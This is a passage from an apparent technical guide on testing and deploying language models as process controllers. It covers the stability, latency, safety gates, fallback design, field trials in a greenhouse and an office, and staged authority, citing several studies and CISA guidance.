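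| Bad gain | The commands have the right sign, but they are too strong or too weak by about the same factor at every deviation. The plant swings or returns very slowly. | The fault remains with the clock paused. Multiplying the commands by a suitable factor removes it. |
| Unfamiliar state | Control is good until the plant leaves the range of the recorded data. Then one wrong answer follows another and the plant stays there. | A new run from that state fails at once, even with the clock paused. The model also scores worse on prompts from its own runs than on the original log. |

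## Changing the design when the closed-loop test fails

The right change depends on the cause found by rerunning the failed test. Lowering the gain does not help if the model misinterprets its instructions, and a larger model that interprets them correctly may respond too late.

### Matching the change to the cause

| Cause | First change to try | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A clearer prompt or a better model. For a constant bias, an integral term in ordinary code. | A larger model may answer later. |
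| Bad gain | Multiply the command by a fixed factor. | A lower gain weakens the response to disturbances. |
| Late answer | A faster model, or decisions that wait for the last command to take effect. | A smaller model may answer worse, and new disturbances wait longer. |
| Unfamiliar state | Instructions for those states, or retraining on the model's own runs. | The new controller may reach new states. |

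Scaling the model's output by 0.2 reduces the tank's gain from an unstable 2.5 to the expert's 0.5. Scaling also helps when actions are delayed. With an action age of 30 seconds, the tank's swings grow at a gain of 0.5 but halve about every minute at 0.25. However, a lower gain also makes the tank less resistant to disturbances. A draught that cools it by 0.1 °C per step leaves it 0.2 °C too cold at a gain of 0.5 and 0.4 °C too cold at 0.25. Scaling doesn't remove an offset caused by the model's own bias, because it shrinks the bias and the correction equally.

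A rate limit caps how far the command can move in one step, so it prevents a single wild answer from being applied to the heater in full. For large deviations, however, the limit acts like a delay. If the command can change by at most 0.1 per step, the expert's rule still corrects a 1 °C deviation without overshoot. With a 5 °C deviation, the heater is still well below its steady setting when the water reaches the setpoint, and the temperature overshoots by 1.4 °C.

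A slow model can control the tank if the software lets each command take full effect before requesting the next. Suppose the software takes a reading, gets an answer after 20 seconds, applies it for one ten-second step, and returns the heater to its steady setting before the next reading. Every reading then includes the full effect of the previous command, and the expert's rule halves the deviation every 30 seconds. With overlapping requests, the same model needed about 110 seconds to halve it and made three times as many calls. But a disturbance just after a reading gets no response for 50 seconds instead of 30. The method also suits only plants that stay steady when the control is at its steady setting, because a plant that drifts by itself would keep drifting during the wait.

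Using a smaller model, or a fast model trained beforehand using a slower one, shortens the delay itself. But *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* reports a pronounced performance gap between models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and warns that running a model on local hardware does not make its control reliable.

When a model fails in unfamiliar states, developers can retrain it on its own runs, as in the turbulent-flow study, but improving the prompt takes less work and is worth trying first. In Rosenthal's distillation column, the prompt told the model to minimise the accumulated error without stating that the error was measured from the operator's targets. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the model treated the disturbed compositions as its new targets in six of ten runs. After Rosenthal added one instruction, this happened in none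 of ten runs, and the median accumulated error fell from 6.40 to 0.13. The change did not worsen control at an operating point where the old prompt had worked. Rosenthal tested the new wording on only one model.

### A slow model above a fast controller

A supervisory arrangement takes a slow or erratic model out of the fast loop. Du and Chan write the model's output as

θ(t_k) = Λ(D(t_k), c(t_k)), with t_{k+1} − t_k ≥ τ.

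Λ is the language model, D is the measurements and event logs it receives, c is the goals and earlier exchanges in its prompt, and τ is its latency. Updates to θ are therefore at least τ apart, and between them the fast controller uses new readings and the most recent θ.

In the tank, for example, a conventional controller could adjust the heater every ten seconds while a model that takes 30 seconds per answer sets the target every five minutes. A 30-second delay made direct control unstable at the expert's gain, but in this design the delay affects only the target.

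Du and Chan point out that engineers already know most of the resulting problems from networked control, where messages between sensors, controllers and actuators can arrive late or get lost.

| Property of the language model | Counterpart in networked control | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Delay | The new parameters rest on an old state of the plant. |
| Failed or timed-out call | Dropout, a lost message | The previous parameters stay in force. |
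| Numbers written as tokens | Quantisation | θ can take only certain values. |
| False but plausible output | Bounded disturbance | θ is wrong by some amount δ. |

To state a stability condition, they split the output into the ideal parameters θ* and an error δ:

θ = θ* + δ, where P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The second part means that an error larger than ε has probability at most β(ε). The condition also requires that the command change at most in proportion to the parameter error, and that the fast loop with ideal parameters be **input-to-state stable**. This means the deviation has a bound like the tank's, with a starting term that fades and a term set by the largest disturbance. If these conditions hold, the plant ends up within a band around its ideal behaviour, which widens with the model's error and the time between updates.

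Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem because each design has to justify its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing. The tank's inner loop meets the condition on the fast controller. It settles on whatever target it receives, so a target error of at most 1 °C leaves a lasting deviation of at most 1 °C.

### Whether the model's error is bounded

The last row of the table is the weakest, as Du and Chan concede. They write that nobody can yet bound δ in general, because a model can be confident when it is wrong, and they rank finding such a bound as the field's most important open problem.

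A hard limit on θ guarantees a bound on its error. If the software accepts only targets between 58 and 62 °C and the ideal target is 60 °C, the error cannot exceed 2 °C, whatever the model writes. The fast loop must be stable at every permitted setting, and the bound is wide if the plant needs a wide range of settings.

Measurement gives a weaker guarantee. If about 300 independent calls produce no large error, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a large error per call is below 1% under the conditions tested. Conformal prediction, which Du and Chan consider the most direct route, uses past cases to set an error threshold that a chosen share of new cases should fall below. It assumes that new cases resemble past ones, which may not hold if the model steers the plant into new states.

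Rare errors still matter in a loop that runs all day, because β(ε) describes a single call. If each call has a 0.1% chance of a large error and the model sets a target every five minutes, the chance of at least one large error is 25% per day. A supervisory arrangement also prolongs each error, because the tank's inner controller closes 97% of the gap to a wrong target within 50 seconds and then keeps the water there until the next update.

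Even tiny errors can do damage if they persist from one update to the next. Suppose sunlight warms the tank by 0.05 °C per step, so the inner rule holds the water 0.1 °C above its target. If the model sets the target to the current temperature at every update, the target rises by 0.1 °C every five minutes, or 1.2 °C an hour. A fixed range for the target would catch this drift, but a limit on the change per update would not. Rosenthal's column drifted in the same way. In one run without a safety check, the share of the lighter liquid in the bottom product rose from the specified 1% to 69%.

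A tester can probe both weaknesses without waiting for the model to fail. The software first replaces one correct target with the worst permitted value and records how far the plant moves. It then introduces a small error and repeats it for many updates in a row.

### A setpoint that the reactor cannot reach

A plant may be unable to reach some values within a permitted range. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which two liquids react and release heat. Three PID loops control the temperature, liquid level and inlet flow, and the model adjusts their setpoints after a fault.

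Suppose deposits build up on the cooling surface. The temperature loop opens the cooling valve until it is fully open, and the reactor still warms up. The model could respond by lowering the temperature setpoint. The new setpoint may be well inside the permitted range, but the valve can't open any further. For example, suppose the reaction releases 100 kW and the fouled surface can remove only 80 kW at the desired temperature. If the heat released is proportional to the inlet flow, cutting the flow by about a fifth reduces it to what the surface can remove.

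In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested two small models from 2024 and 2025 on this reactor in simulation. After a fault, the model proposed three setpoints and the software simulated their effect. If the reactor did not recover in the simulation, the model received the reasons and tried again. After five failed retries, a fixed fallback policy took over. A run counted as a success only if the model's own proposal passed, not if the fallback kept the reactor going.

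| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The overall difference between the models could be due to chance, but the difference in the stuck-valve case is unlikely to be. In that case, GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two more attempts and always found workable setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first proposal failed. Simulator feedback can therefore correct a small mistake, but it did not help GPT-4o-mini, which kept proposing the wrong kind of remedy.

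The simulator also had information about which fault had occurred. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator cannot check a response to a fault that nobody has modelled, and that a mismatch between simulator and plant would require wider margins.

### Limits, simulation and second opinions

The fastest checks should run first. Ordinary code can quickly confirm that a setpoint exists, is in range and is allowed in the plant's current mode, so the model can have many attempts. Simulation takes longer, so there is time for only a few attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend in their tutorial that each rejection message include which limit the proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator, because the model then needs fewer attempts.

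The software should reject an invalid value instead of moving it to the nearest valid one. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, which uses a language model to configure a controller for computing resources, explains that silently repairing a value replaces one wrong answer with another, while rejecting it keeps the last accepted settings and leaves the failure visible.

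Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several kinds of check on a simulated plant in which a stirred-tank reactor feeds a distillation column. They defined 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without a supervisor, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The five designs were:

- apply any command that the plant's interface accepts
- ask the same model, in a second call, to judge the proposal
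- simulate the proposal for 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant
- check by fixed rules that the proposal cites real measurements, names the hazard and stays within the model's authority
- apply the fixed rules and also simulate the proposal.

With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when there was no check, in 15 with the model as judge and in 7 with the fixed rules. With the other three models, the designs with a check had 5 to 8 stops. The judge is a weak safeguard because it can make the same errors as the model it reviews.

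The improvement from the fixed rules is large, but each combination ran only once per scenario, and the designs may also have differed in how the model planned its response. The simulated checks used a perfect copy of the plant, which would not be available for a real plant. In four scenarios, all with a loss of cooling in the condenser, an offline search found no single action that would have saved the plant. A better prompt or check cannot fix these cases, so the engineers would have to give the supervisor other actions or change the plant.

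Rosenthal's safety gate also simulates each proposal for 30 minutes and blocks it if the column would break any of nine limits. At the operating point where the model had drifted with the disturbed column, the gate cut the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49. But none of the runs examined returned to the specification within the hour. The gate allowed the early steps of the drift because each was harmless by itself. When it finally blocked a proposal, it substituted the last accepted target, which had already drifted.

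The gate also blocked many proposals only because the target purity of the top product, 99%, was also the upper safety limit, so the slightest overshoot broke the limit. This caused 534 of the 590 blocks. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself, and all 50 runs ended at the first step because there was no earlier target to fall back on. A target needs to be at least as far from the limit as the fast controller normally overshoots.

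### Choosing the fallback

Engineers can easily prevent such first-step failures by approving a starting target before the run. For later failures, the last accepted target is a good fallback only while it still suits the plant. Also keeping an older, independently approved target protects against slow drift.

In *OperAItor*, both the judge and the fixed rules leave the settings unchanged when the model runs out of attempts. This is sensible in normal operation, but after a fault the plant usually stopped if nobody intervened. With the simulated check, the software instead applies the best proposal so far if the simulation predicts a better result than doing nothing, and it schedules another decision for ten minutes later.

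The handover itself can disturb the plant, because a PID controller that takes over with an outdated integral term may suddenly move the actuator. When the controllers in *OperAItor* take over, they avoid this by setting the integral term to the value that reproduces the present command. They also stop accumulating the deviation when an actuator has reached its limit. Otherwise the integral term would keep growing while a setpoint is out of reach, and the controller would respond late once the plant recovered.

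### Switching between stable settings

A loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable if the model changes the setting too often or too strongly. Suppose sunlight makes the tank settle 1 °C too warm, and the model lowers the target by 2.5 °C. The inner controller follows, and the water settles 1.5 °C too cold. The model then raises the target by 3.75 °C, again 2.5 times the deviation, and the water settles 2.25 °C too warm. The deviation grows by half at every update. The model's gain therefore still matters in a supervisory arrangement, and here it must stay below 2 for the deviation to shrink.

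When the model changes the controller's weights, switching can be harmful even without such an overreaction. Take two connected tanks and two settings, A and B. Each setting halves both deviations at every step, but A also adds 1.2 times the second tank's deviation to the first, and B adds 1.2 times the first tank's deviation to the second:

A: x₁(next) = 0.5x₁ + 1.2x₂, x₂(next) = 0.5x₂
B: x₁(next) = 0.5x₁, x₂(next) = 1.2x₁ + 0.5x₂

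The deviations eventually fade under either setting alone, but they almost double every two steps if the model alternates between A and B at every step. If both tanks start 1 °C too warm, this alternation leaves the second tank 4.4 °C too warm after four steps.

The usual remedy is a minimum **dwell time**, which holds each setting until the deviations have had time to shrink. In this example, a dwell time of three steps is enough, whatever the order of the settings. Changing a setpoint can have the same effect as changing a controller weight if the plant responds differently at different operating points, as most chemical reactors do.

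A control loop that is stable at each set of PID gains can still become unstable when the controller switches between them. Nosrati and colleagues describe designs in which a language model keeps refining the gains during operation, and say that this maintains stability. Du and Chan note, however, that published work has hardly analysed stability when a language model triggers the switches. A tester should therefore include runs in which the software alternates between the most different permitted settings as fast as the design allows.

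### Whether the model still contributes anything

One objection is that the model may have little effect on the plant once limits, simulations and a fast controller surround it, and Rosenthal's results support this. In three of five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run and substituted the specification. The model had no influence on the column after the first step, yet the accumulated error was as low as without the gate or lower. Someone who looked only at the column would have wrongly concluded that the model controlled it well.

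The resource-management study raises the same doubt. Its score is 0 when the settings match the best ones found by search and 1 when they are no better than the defaults. The best tuned model scored 0.28, and a simple table of stored settings scored 0.31 when it was given the correct meaning of each request. The model was more useful for understanding requests. When requests used new wording, a conventional parser's score rose to 0.84, while models trained in stages, with earlier examples repeated, scored 0.37 to 0.38.

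If the model contributes little, that is a reason to question the model rather than the safeguards. If a table works as well, the plant should use the table. The case for a language model is stronger in responding to faults. *OperAItor* reports 18 stops without a supervisor and 5 to 8 with most of the checked designs. But that baseline was easy to beat, because 12 of the 20 scenarios include a tripped pump with a working spare, which an ordinary rule could start.

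Safeguards hide faults only if the test scores the plant alone, so the software should also log every proposal, every rejection and every use of the fallback. A report can then give both how well the plant ran and how often the model's own proposal was responsible. The success rule in *From Detection to Action* follows this principle.

### Testing the new assembly

After any of these changes, the tester has to repeat the full closed-loop test, with these versions for comparison.

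| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Complete assembly | How well the plant runs in the intended design |
| Same assembly with fixed settings instead of the model | Whether the model improves control |
| Same assembly with a simple rule instead of the model | Whether the task needs a language model |
| Model without the checks, in simulation only | How many faults the checks correct or hide |

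Testing the design without the model can show that the model makes control worse, which a count of failed runs can miss. When Rosenthal placed the model above the column's ordinary PID controllers, all 50 runs finished, but the accumulated error under each of the four disturbances was higher than with the PID controllers alone. After a 20% rise in feed, it was 1.02 with the model and 0.33 without it.

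The checks also need testing. The tester can give them proposals known to be harmful or good, and count how many harmful ones they allow and how many good ones they block. Both counts matter because a check that blocks every proposal looks safe until a fault requires a setpoint change, which it would also block.

Checks also take time. In the reactor tests in *From Detection to Action*, a single call took two to three seconds, but a complete run, with simulation and repeated attempts, averaged 43 to 52 seconds. *OperAItor* paused the plant during each decision, which could involve up to four proposals, so its results do not include this delay. A live-clock test has to count the time taken by every call, simulation and repeated attempt.

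The tutorial recommends saving the fault scenarios and replaying them after every model update. The new version passes if the checks accept its proposals, even if it words them differently from the old one.

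## Moving from a simulator to physical equipment

A physical plant keeps changing while the model computes, whereas a simulator can pause. The plant is also subject to disturbances that the simulator's builders did not include. Researchers have tested language models on a pair of laboratory heaters, in a small greenhouse and in a working office.

### Two heaters on a laboratory bench

Vyas and Mercangöz ran the same kind of controller on physical heaters and in a simulator of them. They set up two small heaters and pointed a fan at one so that it lost heat faster. The model had to keep the average of the two temperatures at a setpoint by choosing a power of 0 to 0.3 W for each heater for the next 30 seconds. The software asked the model to revise any proposal that would not bring the average closer to the setpoint or that included a power outside the allowed range.

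The bench tests were hard to repeat because room and starting temperatures varied, so the researchers built the simulator and paused it while the model was computing.

| | Physical heaters | Paused simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inference time | 34.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Shortest and longest | 10.6 and 72.7 s | 5.1 and 93.0 s |
| Revisions by GPT-3.5 | 59 | 19 |
| Time-weighted error, PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
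| Time-weighted error, GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |

Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the longer times on hardware mainly to the revisions. Each revision request included the latest temperatures. On the bench, the heaters had kept running on the old setting in the meantime, so these temperatures no longer matched the state the model had been working from. This mismatch often led to further revisions, which gave the temperatures more time to drift. In the simulator, the temperatures stayed the same from the first attempt to the last.

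The delay also meant that the prompt was wrong to assume each power setting would last 30 seconds. The average decision took 34 seconds, so a setting often stayed on longer than the model had planned. One remedy is to take a single reading per decision, forecast the temperatures for when the command will take effect, and use that forecast in every revision.

Latency cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy, however. PID responds almost instantly, yet its error rose by 0.55 degrees on the hardware, while GPT-3.5's rose by 0.41. The hardware must have differed from the simulator in other ways that affected both controllers. GPT-3.5 looks better relative to PID on the hardware. Its error was three times as large as PID's in the simulator but only 35% larger on the hardware. Vyas and Mercangöz call the two controllers' performance similar, which fits only the hardware results. The study did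 not include a simulator run with the hardware's delays, which would have isolated the effect of latency.

GPT-4o gave smoother commands than the older GPT-3.5 in the paused simulator, but its error was higher, at 0.82. It also needed 32 revisions, which caused no delay in this test but would have on the bench. GPT-4o-mini had an error of 1.29, and two small Llama models had errors of 1.88 and 2.12. The study gives one value per model and no measure of spread, so a repeat could reverse the order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

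The models also made mistakes in physics. In one example, the predicted temperature was 0.1 K too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 K too high after 30. Vyas and Mercangöz describe two possible causes of such errors, ignoring heat loss and calculating the whole interval in a single step. The first fits the numbers much better. By the constants in the prompt, a heater at the starting temperature loses about 0.23 W to the room, and its maximum power is only 0.3 W. A single step that included this loss would have been wrong by about 0.1 K after 30 seconds. A model that ignores the loss expects too much warming from each setting and tends to choose too little power.

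GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024, and current models are much better at such calculations, though long reasoning still makes some of them slow. Newer models can control temperature well, as Qwen-3 14B did in Østensen and colleagues' heated box. But three studies from 2026 used simulations of an office (Bhatt and colleagues), a distillation column (Rosenthal) and a chemical plant (*OperAItor*), so they cannot show how much performance a newer model loses on real equipment.

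### A greenhouse and its predictors

Rasheed and colleagues used a physical greenhouse the size of a large box, containing live vegetation, a 100-watt heater and a fan. They measured its temperature once a minute. GPT-4o chose the heater setting and switched the fan on or off. It either worked alone or used a database of earlier experiments or one of three predictors: a linear formula, a neural network with memory (an LSTM), or a hybrid that corrects a physics equation with a neural network.

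All the versions followed the changing setpoint, but some of those with a predictor kept oscillating once they were close to it. The LSTM and hybrid predictors forecast temperatures much more accurately than the linear formula. The LSTM version was among the best at control, but the hybrid version was in the middle of the range, like the linear one. A more accurate predictor therefore did not ensure better tracking.

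Two logged decisions suggest why. In both, the greenhouse was at 27 °C, the surrounding air was at 23 °C and the setpoint was 30 °C. The model ran its predictor on four heater settings with the fan off.

| Heater setting | LSTM forecast (°C) | Hybrid forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.80 | 27.60 |
| 0.5 | 28.43 | 28.43 |
| 0.8 | 28.93 | 28.83 |
| 1 | 30.08 | 28.97 |

A better forecast does not help a controller that misreads it. With the LSTM's forecast, the language model chose a heat setting of 0.8, recorded in the log as the setting that came closest to 30 °C. Full heat came much closer. The language model's explanation was that full heat could cause an overshoot, but the forecast overshoot was only 0.08 °C.

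With the hybrid predictor, the model chose full heat. That choice followed from the forecast, but the forecast is doubtful. It predicts that the greenhouse will warm by 0.6 °C with the heater off and cooler air outside, which would require another source of heat, such as warmth stored in the heater. At full heat, the two predictors' forecasts differ by more than 1 °C. Their average accuracy on recorded temperatures doesn't show which is right about a particular command.

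The version with the database also tracked well, but mostly ran the heater close to fully on or fully off. In one logged decision, its query returned past temperatures, heater settings and fan states, but not the setpoints that the earlier controller was following. Without the setpoints, these records don't show whether full heat was a response to a large or a small deviation. A tester should check that any examples taken from a log include the setpoints.

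Rasheed and colleagues also tried a prompt that put low fan use ahead of accuracy. The versions with predictors used the fan less, but their errors grew when the setpoint fell, because the fan is the main way to cool the greenhouse. A test with only rising setpoints would not have shown these larger errors.

### Setpoints in a working office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to choose heating setpoints in a Yokohama office with seven air-conditioning units and about 19 people present on an average day. Every two hours, the model received the temperatures, the weather, estimated power use and the workers' comfort ratings. The prompt included a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C, and the software used the most frequent of the model's ten answers. Human operators then checked the settings, and the workers could apply them at the thermostats.

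Compared with a fixed setpoint of 23 °C, electricity use fell by 47.9%, and a score based on the workers' comfort ratings improved by 26.4%. A second version, which also received a description of an overhead map of people and temperatures, cut electricity use by 35.0% and improved comfort by about the same amount as the first.

These are real measurements from an occupied building, but the trial was short and covered only one winter. It ran in two periods between 15 January and 8 March, separated by a break of more than two weeks. That leaves at most 30 weekdays for the three conditions, or about ten each if the researchers divided them evenly. They did not choose the days for each condition by the weather, and a regression that adjusted for outdoor temperature and occupancy still found large savings.

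The baseline was also easy to beat on energy. In several of the cases Sawada and colleagues describe, the model chose 19 or 20 °C, or switched units off after workers reported being comfortable. A fixed setpoint of 20 °C, or a simple rule for switching off units, might have saved much of that energy, but the trial tested neither. Sawada and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in another office, where model predictive control, a conventional method, cut heating and cooling energy use by 40% over two months.

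Bhatt and colleagues take the smaller saving with the map as a sign that redundant information can make the model's decisions worse. Sawada and colleagues give another possible reason. Without the map, the model sometimes switched off heating in areas where people were sitting but had sent no feedback. The map showed where these people were, so the model could keep the heating on. Some of the extra saving without the map may therefore have come from heating occupied areas less.

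Delay hardly matters in this design because the room warms slowly, the model has two hours between decisions, and the units' own controllers handle the fast corrections. The result supports using GPT-4 for slow supervisory control with people checking the settings, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could control a heater directly.

### How rare such trials are

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), published from 2023 to March 2026. They judged none of the systems ready for routine use. Only four studies reached a pilot in a real building, and two of those report the same Yokohama trials.

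Fifteen of the 66 studies were mainly about control. Twelve of these used only simulation, two were the Yokohama papers, and one analysed recorded data from a commercial building. Neubauer and colleagues point to three simulation studies that had promising results but did not test real disturbances, network latency, operator intervention or equipment faults. They also found a study of a hospital's cooling plant presented as a field study, although its methods section describes a simulator calibrated to the plant. Readers should therefore check whether the model controlled physical equipment or a simulator.

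The review excludes preprints, so it misses some of the newest work, and one person classified all the studies. But the shortage of field trials is so large that reclassifying a few studies would not change the conclusion.

### Official guidance on language models and safety

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

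The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be too unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. In the guidance, "safety" means preventing physical harm to people or property, so the advice applies to decisions such as when to shut down an overheating heater. It does not rule out letting a model choose setpoints within limits enforced by other equipment. For example, the tank could have a separate cut-out, with its own thermometer, that switches the heater off at 70 °C. The model would have no connection through which it could change that limit.

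CISA and its partner agencies recommend limiting what AI used for control in general may do without a human in the loop. They note that AI may be too slow for a plant's timing requirements, and that problems can escalate before an operator notices them. They also want owners to consider first whether an established method would work.

The models have become more accurate on average since the guidance appeared, but the objection still applies because a safety function has to work in rare emergencies, including those in which the network or the model provider has failed.

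The agencies recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and only then in production. The more realistic systems can include hardware in the loop, which typically connects the real control hardware to a simulated plant. The agencies also recommend that owners set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The guidance doesn't give numbers for these thresholds, so each owner has to derive them from the plant.

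### Five stages of authority

A practical sequence gives the model more influence over the plant at each stage.

| Stage | What moves the plant | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The existing controller, in the past | Valid commands with the right direction and gain, including on recorded disturbances |
| Shadow operation | The existing controller, now | Latencies, invalid answers and lost connections within the planned limits |
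| Advice to an operator | The operator, who may accept a proposal | Good results from accepted proposals, and an explanation for each rejected one |
| Narrow limits | The model, within a small range | Stable repeated runs, few takeovers and few commands at the limit |
| Wider limits | The model, within a larger range | The same evidence again for every new range, season or operating mode |

The sequence agrees with the advice of several sources. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest using language models as advisers in non-critical roles before letting them control anything. Neubauer and colleagues consider the most credible next step for HVAC control to be a language model that recommends setpoints, subject to approval by a physics model. They also want designers to specify the fallback, the conditions for bypassing the language model and the required safety tests before giving it more autonomy.

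The model also has to pass a closed-loop test in a simulator before an operator acts on its advice, because in replay and shadow operation the model's commands don't affect the measurements it receives.

### Why shadow operation is still an offline test

In **shadow operation**, the model receives live readings and produces commands, but the software only records the commands while the existing controller runs the plant. This is an offline test by the definition used for the tank, because none of the readings depends on the model's earlier answers, even though the live readings make it look like real operation.

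A controller with a gain of 2.5 could therefore shadow the expert on the tank for a year without causing an oscillation. Whenever it computed too large a correction, the expert's command would be applied instead and bring the tank back to the setpoint.

If the prompt includes earlier commands, the tester also has to choose between showing the model's and the existing controller's. The model's commands did not cause the temperatures that followed, so listing them makes the history inconsistent. Listing the existing controller's commands keeps the history consistent, but can hide a model's tendency to copy its previous command. Neither prompt matches what the model will receive when it controls the equipment.

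A running total of past deviations causes another problem. Suppose the model uses a second thermometer that reads 0.1 °C higher than the existing controller's. In shadow operation, its readings show a permanent deviation that the model's commands cannot remove. With a reading every ten seconds, the total reaches 36 after an hour. Even if the integral term multiplies this by only 0.01, the model's first real command will include 0.36 °C of unnecessary cooling per step. The software therefore has to reset the total at the handover.

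Shadow operation is still worthwhile, because it tests the connections to the plant and measures latency under real conditions. With a request every ten seconds, one week gives about 60,000 latency measurements, enough to estimate even rare delays well. The tester can replay the measured delays in the simulator with a live clock. These delays may still be too short, because a well-controlled plant produces few of the difficult prompts that take longer to answer.

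The risk to the plant is also low if data can leave its network but not enter it. CISA and its partners prefer such designs, where the plant's systems send data out and the AI system has no permanent access back in. This design works for shadow operation and for advice that an operator enters by hand. A model that controls the plant directly needs a path into the network for its commands, which calls for a new security review.

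### Advice from the model, decisions by the operator

Once an operator acts on the model's proposals, those proposals affect later readings. This closes the loop through the operator, whose judgement becomes part of the controller. If operators reject the worst tenth of the proposals, the plant may run well even though the model would fail on its own. The tester can run the rejected proposals in the simulator to see how they would have affected the plant.

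An operator also adds delay. If reading and approving a proposal takes a minute, this stage cannot test direct control of the example tank, where the expert's rule becomes unstable at an action age of 30 seconds. This stage suits setpoints that change every few minutes or hours, as in the Yokohama office. A fast direct controller needs a physical test rig instead, with equipment that is safe to lose.

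Operators may also come to accept proposals without checking them. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can reduce people's attention and erode the skills needed to run a plant by hand. A rising acceptance rate may therefore mean that the model has improved or that operators have stopped checking. Inserting a few deliberately bad proposals in a training simulator can show whether operators are still checking.

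### Starting with narrow limits

The model can act without approval within narrow limits. If it supervises, it might choose the tank's target temperature between 59.5 and 60.5 °C. If it controls the heater directly, the software could limit the model's command to ±0.1 °C per step around the steady heater setting and return control to PID if the water is more than 1 °C from the setpoint.

Narrow command limits can hide an unstable gain, because they also limit the temperature swings. With a gain of 2.5, the tank's temperature swung by about 0.5 °C when commands were limited to ±1. With a limit of ±0.1, it swings by only about 0.05 °C, which a thermometer with a random error of 0.1 °C would hardly show. The instability is still visible in the commands, which jump from one limit to the other at almost every step. A tester should therefore count how often the model's commands reach the limit,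 and find out why before widening it.

Narrow limits also restrict useful corrections. If a draught cools the tank by 0.2 °C per step, a command limited to 0.1 °C per step cannot stop the fall, and the PID controller will have to take over. The log should separate these takeovers from those the model caused. Both count when reporting how often the model could run the plant, but only a takeover the model caused is a reason not to give it more authority.

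Consecutive hours of steady operation on physical equipment are not independent runs either, so setpoint changes and safe, deliberate disturbances make better use of the test time.

### Widening the limits

Each wider range lets the model bring the plant to states it could not reach before, so success within narrow limits doesn't justify removing them all at once. For the tank, the next step could be a target range of 59 to 61 °C, with the same disturbances and takeover rules. If control remains good, the tester can widen the range again. Comparing the measured temperatures with the simulator's predictions at each step shows whether the simulator is still accurate enough to test the next range.

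Some conditions take time to occur. The Yokohama trials, for example, cannot show how the controller would handle cooling in August. For systems that adapt to occupants' comfort, Neubauer and colleagues ask for a trial covering at least one full heating or cooling season. Faults such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor are too rare to wait for and may be too dangerous to cause on the real plant, so the controller's response to them has to be tested in the simulator or on a test rig. A plant owner may reasonably decide to keep the narrow limits permanently if they already provide most of the benefit.

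Control also has to be easy to take back from the model. The PID controller should keep receiving readings while the model is controlling the plant, so that it can take over smoothly. Operators need to practise the takeover, including with the network disconnected.

If the model or its prompt changes, the new version goes back to replay. Neubauer and colleagues note that providers can update hosted models without notice, which could replace the tested controller while the plant is running. The plant owner therefore needs either a model on local hardware or a fixed hosted version, with a contract that requires the provider to give notice before retiring it. The new version can run in shadow operation while the old version or the conventional controller runs the plant.
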